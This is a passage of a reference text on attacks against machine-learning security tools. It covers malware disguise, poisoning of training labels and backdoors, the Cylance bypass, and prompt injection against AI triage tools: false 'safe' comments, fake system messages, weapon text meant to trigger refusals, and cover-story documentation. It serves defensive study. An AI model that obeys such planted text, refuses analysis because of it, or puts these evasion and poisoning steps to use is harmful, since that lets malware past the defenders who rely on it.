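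The attack also works fairly well against preprocessed files. When the researchers first ran every file through software that removes dead code and simplifies the graph, the attack's success rate fell to 80% against MalGraph, 94% against Magic and 75% against MalConv. They also wrote a rule to detect MalGuise's characteristic pattern of calls, padding and jumps. It caught 97% of the disguised files but also flagged 52% of harmless ones.

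MalGuise did much worse against AdvDA, a detector that converts each file into an image and adapts every month to new malware. In tests by Li and colleagues, MalGuise succeeded on only 13% of the files, compared with more than 90% against MalConv. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 100% against AdvDA. Li and colleagues think that MalGuise's changes have little effect on the image model because they affect only a few scattered places, whereas the gradient attack adjusts every pixel. But the gradient attack had full access to the model and didn't have to produce a program. Its success shows that some images evade AdvDA, but not whether any working malware converts into one of those images.

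### Learning a policy

MalGuise begins a new search for every file, whereas REPLICANT, an attack by McFadden and colleagues, learns a general strategy for disguising Android malware and applies it to files it has never processed. It uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action based on the file's current state.

The policy first chooses whether to modify the app or submit it to the detector. If it modifies the app, it then chooses which piece of code to add from a collection taken from harmless apps, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. Each added piece or failed submission subtracts one point, while a success adds as many points as the maximum number of steps. The policy therefore scores higher when it succeeds with fewer changes and queries.

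At the start of training nearly every submission fails, so the policy could learn never to submit anything. McFadden and colleagues therefore force a submission every ten steps and do not penalize the policy for it. They also block pointless actions, such as adding code that contributes no new features or resubmitting an unchanged app.

The attacker does the training on a surrogate, a substitute detector they own. During the attack, the real target returns only "malicious" or "harmless". The researchers tested seven detectors with two training periods and three feature sets, which ranged from 379 to 11,912 features. That makes 42 possible surrogates and 42 possible targets, or 1,764 pairs.

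The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection within twenty queries. It counts only malware that every detector had caught before modification. In the matched pairs, the surrogate and target have the same design, features and training period but different training data.

| Attack | Matched pairs | All 1,764 pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
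| Pierazzi and colleagues' method | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The random attack used the same pieces of code and the same restrictions on pointless actions, but chose everything else at random. It still got 59.4% of the malware through, about three-quarters of REPLICANT's success rate, without any learned strategy. Two other published attacks did about as well as the random one, at 61.5% and 56.6%. They rely on changes in the detector's confidence score, and in this test they could get scores only from the surrogate.

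McFadden and colleagues also tested the traditional form of transfer. They used REPLICANT to produce apps that fooled the surrogate, then submitted those apps unchanged to the target. Only 43.3% evaded detection, compared with 78.8% when the policy attacked the target directly.

A finished app is changed only until the surrogate classifies it as harmless. The target's boundary between malicious and harmless is different, so the target may still flag the app. A policy contains more general knowledge about which code makes a given kind of malware look harmless, and it can add more code if the target still flags the app. When the surrogate and target differed only in design, the policy succeeded 87.4% of the time and finished apps succeeded 44.7% of the time. When they differed in design, features and training period, the figures were 73.0% and 41.3%. Differences in features reduce success more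 than differences in design because some of the added code may not affect anything the target measures.

Part of the policy's advantage comes from getting twenty attempts, while a finished app gets one. On average, the policy needed about three queries to overtake the finished apps. An attacker who could risk only one or two submissions might do just as well with a finished app.

The 78.8% success rate also depends on how the researchers labelled their data. It rose to 94.1% when they counted an app as malware only if four antivirus products flagged it, instead of two, partly because the cleaner labels gave the attacker better surrogates. The researchers also calculated each modified app's features from the known effects of the added pieces. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the same piece can have different side effects in different apps, so some of the apps might score differently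 once built.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published an attack on Cylance, BlackBerry's antivirus product, which used a neural network. They called themselves "not AI experts". One of them said the analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

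*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber gained close to white-box access to a product they could install themselves. With detailed logging switched on, Cylance recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. The researchers then took the software apart and wrote a small program that called its scoring function directly, so they could test any file.

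Many of the model's 7,000 features depended on the text strings in a file. Cylance had also added a list of a few dozen program families that could override the model's verdict. One entry was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the company had once had trouble with false alarms about this game, and that retraining had left the model biased towards anything resembling it. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and added them to the end of Mimikatz, which raised its score to 999.

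They later cut the added text to 60 KB by keeping only strings that the model recognised. After they added this text several times to a sample of 384 malicious files, Cylance marked 88.54% of the files as harmless. That figure includes any files that Cylance would have missed anyway, so it isn't quite an attack success rate.

The bypass works like the last column of the toy example. It is vulnerable to preprocessing, because a defender can make the software ignore or flag the extra text.

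BlackBerry (2019) responded to the bypass of its Cylance product with three fixes. It added checks for tampering to the part that extracts features, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. However, the researchers had run modified files on machines with Cylance installed, and no other part of the product stopped the files.

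BlackBerry found a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw. The notice says the attack would take little effort at either rate. CERT expected the patch to stop these particular strings, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers room to try something similar.

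In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but it had been unable to check the company edition. BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) then reported that SE Labs, a testing firm, had tried the original technique and some others on the company edition at BlackBerry's request, and that the product had detected every variation. The two reports concern different editions, so both may be right.

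### Network traffic and phishing pages

Network intrusion detectors often classify flows, which are summaries of exchanges between two computers. A flow's features depend on each other, so if an attacker sends more packets, for example, the average packet size has to change to match. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) therefore separates features that the attacker can set from those that software must recalculate and those that stay fixed. It lets the attacker change the number of packets in both directions, while *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* allows direct changes only to packets that the attacker sends, along with timing and overall rates. The latter study's assumption seems safer, since an attacker can influence a server's replies but seldom controls them. It also treats roughly doubling a typical feature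 as plausible. Larger changes may make the attack fail, because a flood of traffic slow enough to look normal may no longer overwhelm its target. *PLAA* (2026) checks for this by comparing the altered traffic's rate with what the attack requires. Attackers also have less opportunity to experiment on someone else's network than on antivirus software they can install at home. Frequent probing of a network can raise alerts, as *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out, yet many published attacks assume unlimited queries, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025).

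A phishing page works only if a person believes it, so preserving its behaviour and keeping it plausible are almost the same constraint. The attacker can even replace the underlying code, provided that the page still looks right in a browser. Pierazzi and colleagues describe text attacks that swap letters for similar-looking characters or words for close synonyms. Both would suit a phishing page, though a defender can undo some of these changes by converting lookalike characters back to ordinary letters. If the detector examines a screenshot, the attacker can use the gradient to alter pixels, as in other image attacks, with only small side effects. Changes to a logo must still work after the image is resized and compressed. The crudely altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe suggest that attackers may not need such precision.

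### Single models and whole products

Most of these success rates come from tests on one static model, while commercial products usually have several layers of detection. Ling and colleagues tried MalGuise, with its improved padding, on five antivirus products, using 1,000 malicious files:

| Product | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 75.0% |
| McAfee | 52.5% |
| Comodo | 36.4% |
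| ClamAV | 32.3% |
| Kaspersky | 13.4% |

All five products did better than the three research models, which the improved attack fooled more than 95% of the time. The extra layers are a likely reason, though the test can't separate their effect from that of differences between the models. Microsoft's product, which Ling and colleagues describe as based on machine learning, was the easiest to fool.

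Pierazzi and colleagues' attack would also work poorly against a dynamic detector, because the code they transplant never executes. The CERT Coordination Center expects machine learning to remain open to manipulation, so it advises developers to keep signatures and rules alongside it, and companies to scan downloads at the network or email server as well.

However, a success rate for single files can understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who may need only one program to get through. At the 13.4% success rate against Kaspersky, an attacker with five different malicious programs would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the scanner if the outcomes were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since a product that detects one disguise may detect the others.

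## Poisoned training data and manufactured false alarms

Poisoning changes what a detector learns, so that undisguised malware gets through or harmless software raises an alarm.

### From upload to training set

Security models are unusually vulnerable to poisoning because their makers need a constant supply of files from strangers. Vendors keep retraining their detectors because of concept drift, and each round gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. A good commercial detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Companies get many of these files, and often the labels too, from services like VirusTotal, which accept uploads from anyone. So many files are very difficult to screen carefully.

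An attacker can't edit those labels, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, found a way to influence them. Antivirus products often recognise malware by a few specific bytes, whereas a machine learning detector summarises much more of the file. A small change can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while the detector's features stay almost the same. One of the files they tested was WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. The attack works like this:

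1. The attacker finds the few bytes in WannaCry that antivirus products recognise, by altering parts of the file and scanning it again.
2. They overwrite those bytes. The file may no longer run, but it only has to serve as training data.
3. They make up to 100 slightly different copies, for example by changing the timestamp, and upload them to a scanning service.
4. The antivirus products pass the copies as harmless, and the service records the verdicts.
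5. A vendor downloads the copies and adds them to its training data with the label "harmless".
6. The next detector learns that files with roughly these features are harmless, so it also passes the original WannaCry.

Yang and colleagues tested data poisoning in an experiment with 13 antivirus products and eight detectors that they ran themselves. Adding five poisoned copies to the training data got WannaCry past four of the eight detectors. With 100 copies, or 0.06% of the training data, it got past all eight.

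Step 4 is the weak point. When the researchers uploaded 30 altered malicious files to VirusTotal, the average number of products that flagged each file fell from 52 to 29. That is still far above EMBER2024's threshold of five, so these files would have kept their malicious labels. The researchers think an attacker could extend the attack to all 70 or so products with few further changes, but they haven't shown it. They also assumed that the vendor would collect and keep the files. A vendor that removes near-duplicates, or scans files again before training, might discard most of the copies.

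Retraining is not the only way in, since attackers can also poison the monitors that tell a company when its model has drifted.

### Degrading a model, targeting one file and planting a backdoor

An attacker who only wants to get WannaCry past a detector has a reason to leave the rest of the model intact. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the detectors' average F1 on ordinary files never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points, so a vendor that checked only overall accuracy would probably notice nothing. Targeting more files requires more poisoned data. One attack targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless files at once, all of which the clean detectors had classified correctly. It reversed the verdict on 92% of them, but the poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training data.

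Other attackers want to ruin the whole model. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sends spam stuffed with dictionary words. After training on it, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks more legitimate mail, as Mason (2008) explained to the SpamBayes mailing list in *interesting paper*.

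Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, used a similar attack on Android malware detectors. They put a tiny, well-known malicious file into the resource folder of a harmless app, where it does nothing. Antivirus products recognise the file and flag the app. The detectors they studied train on those antivirus labels but ignore the resource folder, so they learn that an app with ordinary features is malware.

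The researchers uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 products flagged each one. No product flagged any of 20,284 apps that the researchers had repackaged without the malicious file. Thirteen is well above most of the thresholds that researchers use for labelling malware. To avoid contaminating other people's data, Lan and colleagues then simulated the poisoning itself. The table shows the effect on two detectors that use DREBIN's features:

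| Poisoned share of training data | Decision trees: detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Neural network: detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Decision trees: false positive rate at 95% detection | Neural network: false positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.2% | 54.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 83.9% | 43.3% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 78.1% | 14.7% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 7.9% | 3.0% | 13.9% |

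The owner of a poisoned model has to accept more false alarms or miss more malware. Poisoning degraded the neural network far more than the decision trees, whose decline at 1% poisoning was well within the variation between runs.

A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. In Severi and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a combination of feature values. The attacker adds it to harmless files, which antivirus products correctly label as harmless, so the attacker doesn't need to influence the labels. The model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker later adds it to malware.

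They tested this on the original EMBER data with a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. They chose features that strongly influenced the model's verdicts, and values that were not strongly tied to either class. After they poisoned 1% of the training set (6,000 files), the detector recognised less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger. A clean detector had caught all of that malware before the trigger was added. The poisoning changed the false positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

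That attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files, which is unrealistic for real programs. Severi and colleagues' software for modifying Windows files could reliably control only 17 features. With the same amount of poison, an attacker who was limited to those features and could only query the model still cut detection of triggered malware from 100% to about 45%. A weaker attacker, who had a fifth of the training data and had to design the trigger on a different model, lowered detection by only about 11 percentage points, but quadrupling the poison increased the drop to about 40 points.

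### The worm that trained its own detector

A system that tolerates random errors may still fail against deliberate ones. Polygraph generated signatures for recognising worms by finding strings that recurred in suspicious network traffic. Its designers reported that it could cope even if 80% of that traffic was noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that defeated it when 50% of the traffic was deliberately crafted noise.

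Their simulated worm sends one fake flow with every real copy of itself. If the target is a honeypot, a decoy machine that treats all incoming traffic as suspicious, it stores both. One kind of Polygraph signature then gives each string $t$ a score

$$\lambda_t = \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{suspicious})}{P(t \mid \text{innocuous})}$$

and adds up the scores of all the strings in a new flow.

Suppose the worm can't work without a certain pair of bytes, which appears in 0.007% of normal traffic. Half of the suspicious flows are real copies of the worm and the rest are fakes, so the pair scores $\log(0.5/0.00007) \approx 8.9$. The attacker puts a longer string that appears in 10% of normal traffic, such as the name of a browser, in every fake flow. The whole string scores only $\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 1.6$. But if the attacker cuts it into ten overlapping pieces, Polygraph counts each piece as a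 separate sign of the worm. A normal request with the full browser name contains all ten pieces and scores about 16, which is more than the worm.

After that, no threshold works, because any threshold low enough to catch the worm also flags at least 10% of normal traffic. In the researchers' tests, the most effective strings were "Firefox/0.10.1" and "shockwave-flash", which each appeared in about 12% of the web requests they had recorded. The researchers had to rebuild Polygraph from its published description because the software wasn't public.

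### False alarms on purpose

Some attackers want to cause false alarms, for example to harm a competitor by getting a detector to block its software. Lan and colleagues simulated this with TikTok. Adding five slightly altered clones of the app, labeled as malicious, was enough to make three detectors flag the real app when they were set to a 1% false positive rate. The clones made up 0.015% of the training data. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack was less reliable, and even 50 clones succeeded only half the time against decision trees.

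Yang and colleagues targeted a security product, the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software, and with 100 poisoned copies they got all eight detectors to flag it. On VirusTotal, too, their attack worked much better at getting harmless files flagged than at hiding malicious ones. No product flagged any of their 30 harmless files before the researchers altered them, but an average of 26 products flagged each file afterwards. Adding something that antivirus products recognise is easier than removing everything they recognise. Nelson and colleagues described an email version of the attack, in which the attacker stops a victim from receiving particular messages.

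An attacker can also hide real alarms among false ones, without access to the training data. The company in the earlier example gets 1,095 alarms a day, of which 95 are real. Suppose an attacker sends it 4,000 harmless files that contain known malicious patterns, and each triggers an alarm. Fewer than 2% of that day's alarms are now real. If the analysts can still examine only 1,095 alarms and choose them at random, they will find about 20 of the 95 real ones.

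Real teams rank their alerts and dismiss similar ones together, so a crude flood of false alarms would do less damage than this. But these files are hard to dismiss because the antivirus products correctly detect a pattern that comes from malware, and an analyst has to work out that it does nothing in this particular file. Lan and colleagues expect such files to waste a significant amount of analysts' time. If a language model reads the alerts first, text that makes it refuse to process them could also create a backlog.

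Raising the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable can make a detector miss much more malware, even when the model is clean. Lan and colleagues' unpoisoned decision trees caught 96.5% of malware at a 1% false positive rate and 85.2% at 0.1%. For a linear detector, the same change cut the detection rate from 92.4% to 60.1%. An attacker who can provoke a company into raising its threshold therefore gets more malware through without disguising any of it.

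### Incidents and allegations

In the best documented incident, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malicious on 7 March 2013. This affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it. Jia and Batchelder explain in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013) that hundreds of crafted clean files had reached the company's automated systems a day earlier. The files contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to detect malware.

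In a talk that October, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the two Microsoft employees said that someone had uploaded about 300 such files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender's location. Many vendors then flagged the files and passed them on to each other. Microsoft's software misclassified them as disguised malware and generated a signature that matched clean code. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files almost caused another false detection. Microsoft also looked for signs that someone had used its products to attack a specific victim, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

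The attack hit a system that writes signatures automatically, so it was closer to the Polygraph case than to the poisoning of a detector like EMBER. But it exploited the same dependence on uploaded files and other vendors' verdicts.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the company of secretly tricking rivals' products into flagging good files. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to induce false positives, but they did not comment on the claim about Kaspersky. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the allegation and said it had also been affected by bad files that an unknown source uploaded to VirusTotal in 2012. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

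Kaspersky acknowledges a public experiment in 2010 that showed how widely a false label can spread. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) quotes the Reuters account, in which ten harmless files were submitted to VirusTotal with a false Kaspersky detection. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky's own statement mentions 20 files. Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian rival Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run a similar test by sending slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and saying that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. *AI under Attack*, by the Kaspersky researchers Chistyakov and Andreev, later described this kind of chain reaction as a way to poison machine learning models, and said that Kaspersky checks outside labels against its own records.

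The backdoors and targeted attacks on malware detectors described above are all experiments, but people have also tried to poison models in public use. One case is the attempt to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report another from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and let users get round the model's restrictions. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of very different sizes. Neither the DeepSeek case nor the Anthropic experiment involves a security product, but a company that builds its AI triage on a general-purpose model also inherits whatever that model learned from public text.

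## Text that misleads AI triage tools

Attackers who can't influence a language model's training can still put text in a file that the model will read. This takes much less skill than searching for the right combination of bytes. A computer skips comments when it runs a script, so an attacker can write anything in them without breaking the malware.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

When an analyst asks an AI triage tool whether a script is malicious, the tool combines the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the contents of the script into one text. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that compiled programs are usually too long to include in full, so tools pass on a selection, such as text strings, section names and imported functions. The model splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generates its answer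 from all of them together.

A developer can put labels around a file's contents to mark where the untrusted material begins and ends. But the model receives the labels as tokens too, and an attacker can write a fake label inside the file. Training a model to give the developer's instructions more weight makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article by the Slovak security company ESET, describes the lack of a dependable boundary between instructions and content as an architectural weakness in today's models.

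A detector like EMBER doesn't have this problem. Adding a sentence to a file changes some of EMBER's counts, but the meaning of the sentence makes no difference.

Security logs are especially exposed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists fields that an attacker can fill in before the defender stores them, including web addresses, user agents, email headers and the usernames in failed logins. An intruder could try to log in with a sentence as the username, and the sentence would reach any model that later reviews the failed attempts. A triage tool can't safely drop a strange passage, as a tool that summarises web pages could, because the passage may be evidence of an attack.

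### False claims that a file is safe

The simplest inserted text tells the model that the file is harmless. An early example is FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that makes a Windows computer connect to the attacker and accept commands. A two-line comment at the top says AI systems don't need to analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by Cisco's threat research team, Talos, reports that no part of the script generates prime numbers. Google has reported FRUITSHELL in real use, although Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems.

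Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes a second malware sample from 2025, which looked unfinished but contained a blunter message that directed the AI to ignore all its previous instructions. According to IT Brew, the message also included a request for a verdict of no malware. Choi and colleagues note that the attempt failed because the model detected it and refused to comply.

### Fake system messages

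Other text imitates messages from the triage tool's own software. macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers that researchers analysed in June 2026, contains 38 fabricated messages in a format like one a triage tool might use to separate data from instructions. The messages report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security flaws in the analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) concludes that they are meant to make an AI agent abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue, so the attacker doesn't need the model to decide that the file is harmless.

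SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the fake messages on a triage tool. When it published its analysis, a month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, none of the static products there flagged the file. The fake messages probably had little to do with that, because they target language models.

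In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) describe a phishing campaign that used a similar disguise. The email contained a link to a fake login page, followed by a large blank space and then text made to look like data from the recipient's web browser. Part of this text is in the first person, as if the AI were describing its own task, and includes a claim that the AI ignores any embedded commands. The attackers apparently hoped that a model would continue in the same voice and focus on the fake browser data instead of the link. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, an email security company whose AI analyst flagged the emails as malicious.

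### Refusal as a way to evade detection

GuardBreaker, the technique that gave ESET's article its name, exploits the safety training that teaches language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help building weapons. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloads and installs more malware. The group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment in the script. A model that reaches the comment may refuse to continue and never analyse the code below it.

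The attack can work even if the model handles requests for help with a weapon exactly as its developer intended. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reported the technique at the end of August, and ESET published its fuller account on 10 September. ESET explains the comment's purpose but gives no example of it stopping a real scanner.

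Other attackers have also put text in malware to deter AI analysis. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) describes spyware that opened with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. SentinelLABS mentions malware containing a string meant to stop Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, from analysing it.

The effect of a refusal depends on the software around the model. If the software raises an alarm only when the model answers "malicious", a refusal lets the file through. If it sends refused files to an analyst, the attacker only gains time, but that may be enough. Cisco Talos warns that refusals can slow or halt an investigation while the intruder is still active, and argues that security teams should control the safety filters on their own AI agents. Refusals also happen without any planted text, because malware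 and intrusions often contain material that a cautious model won't discuss, so an analyst who sees a refusal can't assume that someone caused it on purpose.

### Harmless text in bulk

The fourth method adds a lot of ordinary text and gives the model no instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, described two phishing emails that Sublime had caught. One was a fake notice about renewing cloud storage. The attacker had copied part of a real Adidas newsletter into it and set the text to size zero, so the security software could read it but the recipient couldn't see it. The other email posed as a healthcare announcement and hid a passage from a romance novel by making the text almost the same colour as the background.

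The trick is a new version of the padding that spammers used against early filters. If 20 of an email's 100 words are suspicious, adding 900 harmless words lowers the suspicious share from 20% to 2%. Attackers still use padding heavily against older filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million such emails between April and July in one retail-themed campaign. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* also reports widespread hidden text in malicious email, but legitimate email contains hidden text too, so a filter can't treat all of it as a sign of fraud.

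Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection. By the definition in this reference, it is closer to ordinary evasion, since the model isn't following the newsletter as an instruction. The label matters when people quote statistics, because they say that nearly all the attacks they see are of this kind, and that the direct commands familiar from the headlines make up less than 1%.

Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week but had not seen the tactic work. This is some evidence that good email security can handle it. But Sublime sells the product that caught these emails, and a company usually can't count attacks it didn't notice.

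Some padding is much cruder. ESET describes a malicious software package that repeated the same short phrase tens of thousands of times before the harmful code. The attacker hoped to fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once.

### Cloudflare's experiment

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat intelligence team found a script with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. The script ran on Workers, a service that lets customers run small programs on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes how the team then tested whether such notices work.

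The researchers inserted different numbers of notices into 100 Workers scripts they knew were malicious or abusive. They gave the scripts to three advanced ("frontier") models and four cheaper, faster ones. In a first round of 2,700 calls, the models saw only short excerpts with the notices at the top, and the notices mostly made the cheaper models more suspicious. In a second round of 18,400 calls, the researchers scattered the notices through the code and gave the models as much of each script as would fit.

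| Scripts in the second round | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| No notices | 67.3% |
| Notices made up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices made up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files over 3 MB, with or without notices | 12–18% |

A few notices sometimes helped the attacker. The most vulnerable of the cheaper models caught 90% of the scripts when they had no notices but only 67% when they had one to 20. Large numbers of notices usually backfired. With 1,000 in each script, one frontier model caught 76%, up from 67%, and another of the cheaper models caught 91%.

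The language of the notices also mattered. One of the cheaper models flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the notices were in Russian, while some models were more likely to accept notices in Estonian. A model that treats Russian comments as a sign of malice has learned a shortcut, and would presumably also raise more false alarms about scripts by honest Russian programmers.

File size had a much larger effect than the notices. The models caught nearly all the scripts under 500 KB, but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB. The large files were mostly code from ordinary software libraries, with the malicious part buried inside.

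Part of this is due to the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. No script over 3 MB could fit into any of them, and the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some models. If the malicious lines were in the part they removed, a model given the shortened script could not have found them. But Cloudflare reports that models also overlooked malicious code that did fit, which it attributes to dilution.

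The way language models work makes dilution plausible. As a model processes a text, it repeatedly calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current step. It turns these relevance scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance score of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If one malicious token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0, the malicious token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 3% among 100,000. Real models make many such calculations in parallel and can learn to give important tokens much higher scores, so in practice a malicious token's weight doesn't fall this predictably as the text gets longer.

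Adding a large volume of code is also less suspicious than adding text meant to persuade the AI, because honest software often includes large libraries. Honest programmers seldom write notices assuring AI reviewers that their code is safe, so each additional notice makes the attack slightly easier to recognize.

The figures for the share of notices are harder to interpret. Twenty notices might be more than 25% of a tiny script but less than 1% of a huge one. The under-1% group probably had more large files, which the models often missed anyway, and the over-25% group was probably mostly small files, which they nearly always caught. So file size may explain some of the difference between 53.3% and 99%. The result for the most vulnerable model is better evidence that a few notices can work, because it comes from adding notices to the same set of scripts.

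Two other features of the experiment limit its use for choosing a model. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so it did not measure false alarms. Cloudflare also left malformed answers out of the comparison by share of notices. With 1,000 or more notices, some frontier models returned garbled text or refused to answer. An automated system that blocks a script only after a clear verdict could then let the script run.

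### A more convincing story

Cloudflare's notices were repetitive and openly addressed to an AI. Choi and colleagues tried a subtler method on Windows malware. To each program they added a small block of text that never executes, written to resemble the documentation of a real security product. The text contains innocent explanations for the suspicious functions that the model finds elsewhere in the file, but no requests to the model.

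Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro originally classified 35 of the 50 malicious files as malicious. With the added text, it classified 30 of those 35 as harmless, an attack success rate of 85.7%. Inserting blunt commands to change the verdict instead of this text changed none of the 35 verdicts to harmless.

Two other models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, called none of the 35 altered files harmless. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71.4% of them as less than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 42.9%. These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may have rated some of them as only suspicious before they were altered. A lower rating can still help an attacker if analysts deal with the most serious alerts first.

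The story's content made a large difference. In an earlier version of the test, Gemini called 40.0% of the files harmless when the text presented them as academic samples, and 51.4% when it presented them as tools for an authorised penetration test. The figure rose to 82.9% when the text described a security product testing itself. Real security products record the screen, monitor the clipboard and start automatically with the computer, so this story explains the evidence rather than just dismissing it. It worked less well on Linux malware, where Gemini called 16 of 40 files harmless. Many of the Linux files looked like programs for hijacking small internet-connected devices, which don't resemble a security product.

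Choi and colleagues also warned the model that text in a file may come from the attacker and that it should verify any claims. With this warning, Gemini classified 15 of the 35 files as harmless, down from 29. The model no longer accepted every claim, but it had no independent way to check where a file came from.

The study is small, and the researchers left all the executable code unchanged but didn't run the modified programs to confirm that they still worked. As a side effect, the added block stopped Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program, from detecting 10 of the 39 files it had caught before, probably because the change altered features that Defender matches against known malware.

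### How the techniques spread

Fetterman collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text meant to influence AI analysis. He grouped them into four families, of which FRUITSHELL is the oldest. He found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four unrelated groups or individuals in the 15 months after its first upload to VirusTotal. Copying a comment takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing whether it works.

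Another piece of text was designed to stop an AI-based sandbox from analysing a file. Talos traced it to a named instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Against a single well-defended target, that is a much lower success rate than most of the attacks on malware detectors described earlier. But those attacks required software to modify programs and often many queries to the detector, while this one requires only a line of text. A model may also give different answers about the same file, so success in 35% of runs doesn't mean that 35% of malware would get through.

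Fetterman argues that the technique has a built-in weakness because text for a language model has to be readable when the model receives it, whereas a packer can hide malicious code until it runs. Defenders can therefore search for the text, and a comment addressed to AI systems is a good reason to look at a file more closely. Talos does this with a tool called CAIRN, which finds suspicious files from their metadata without downloading or running them.

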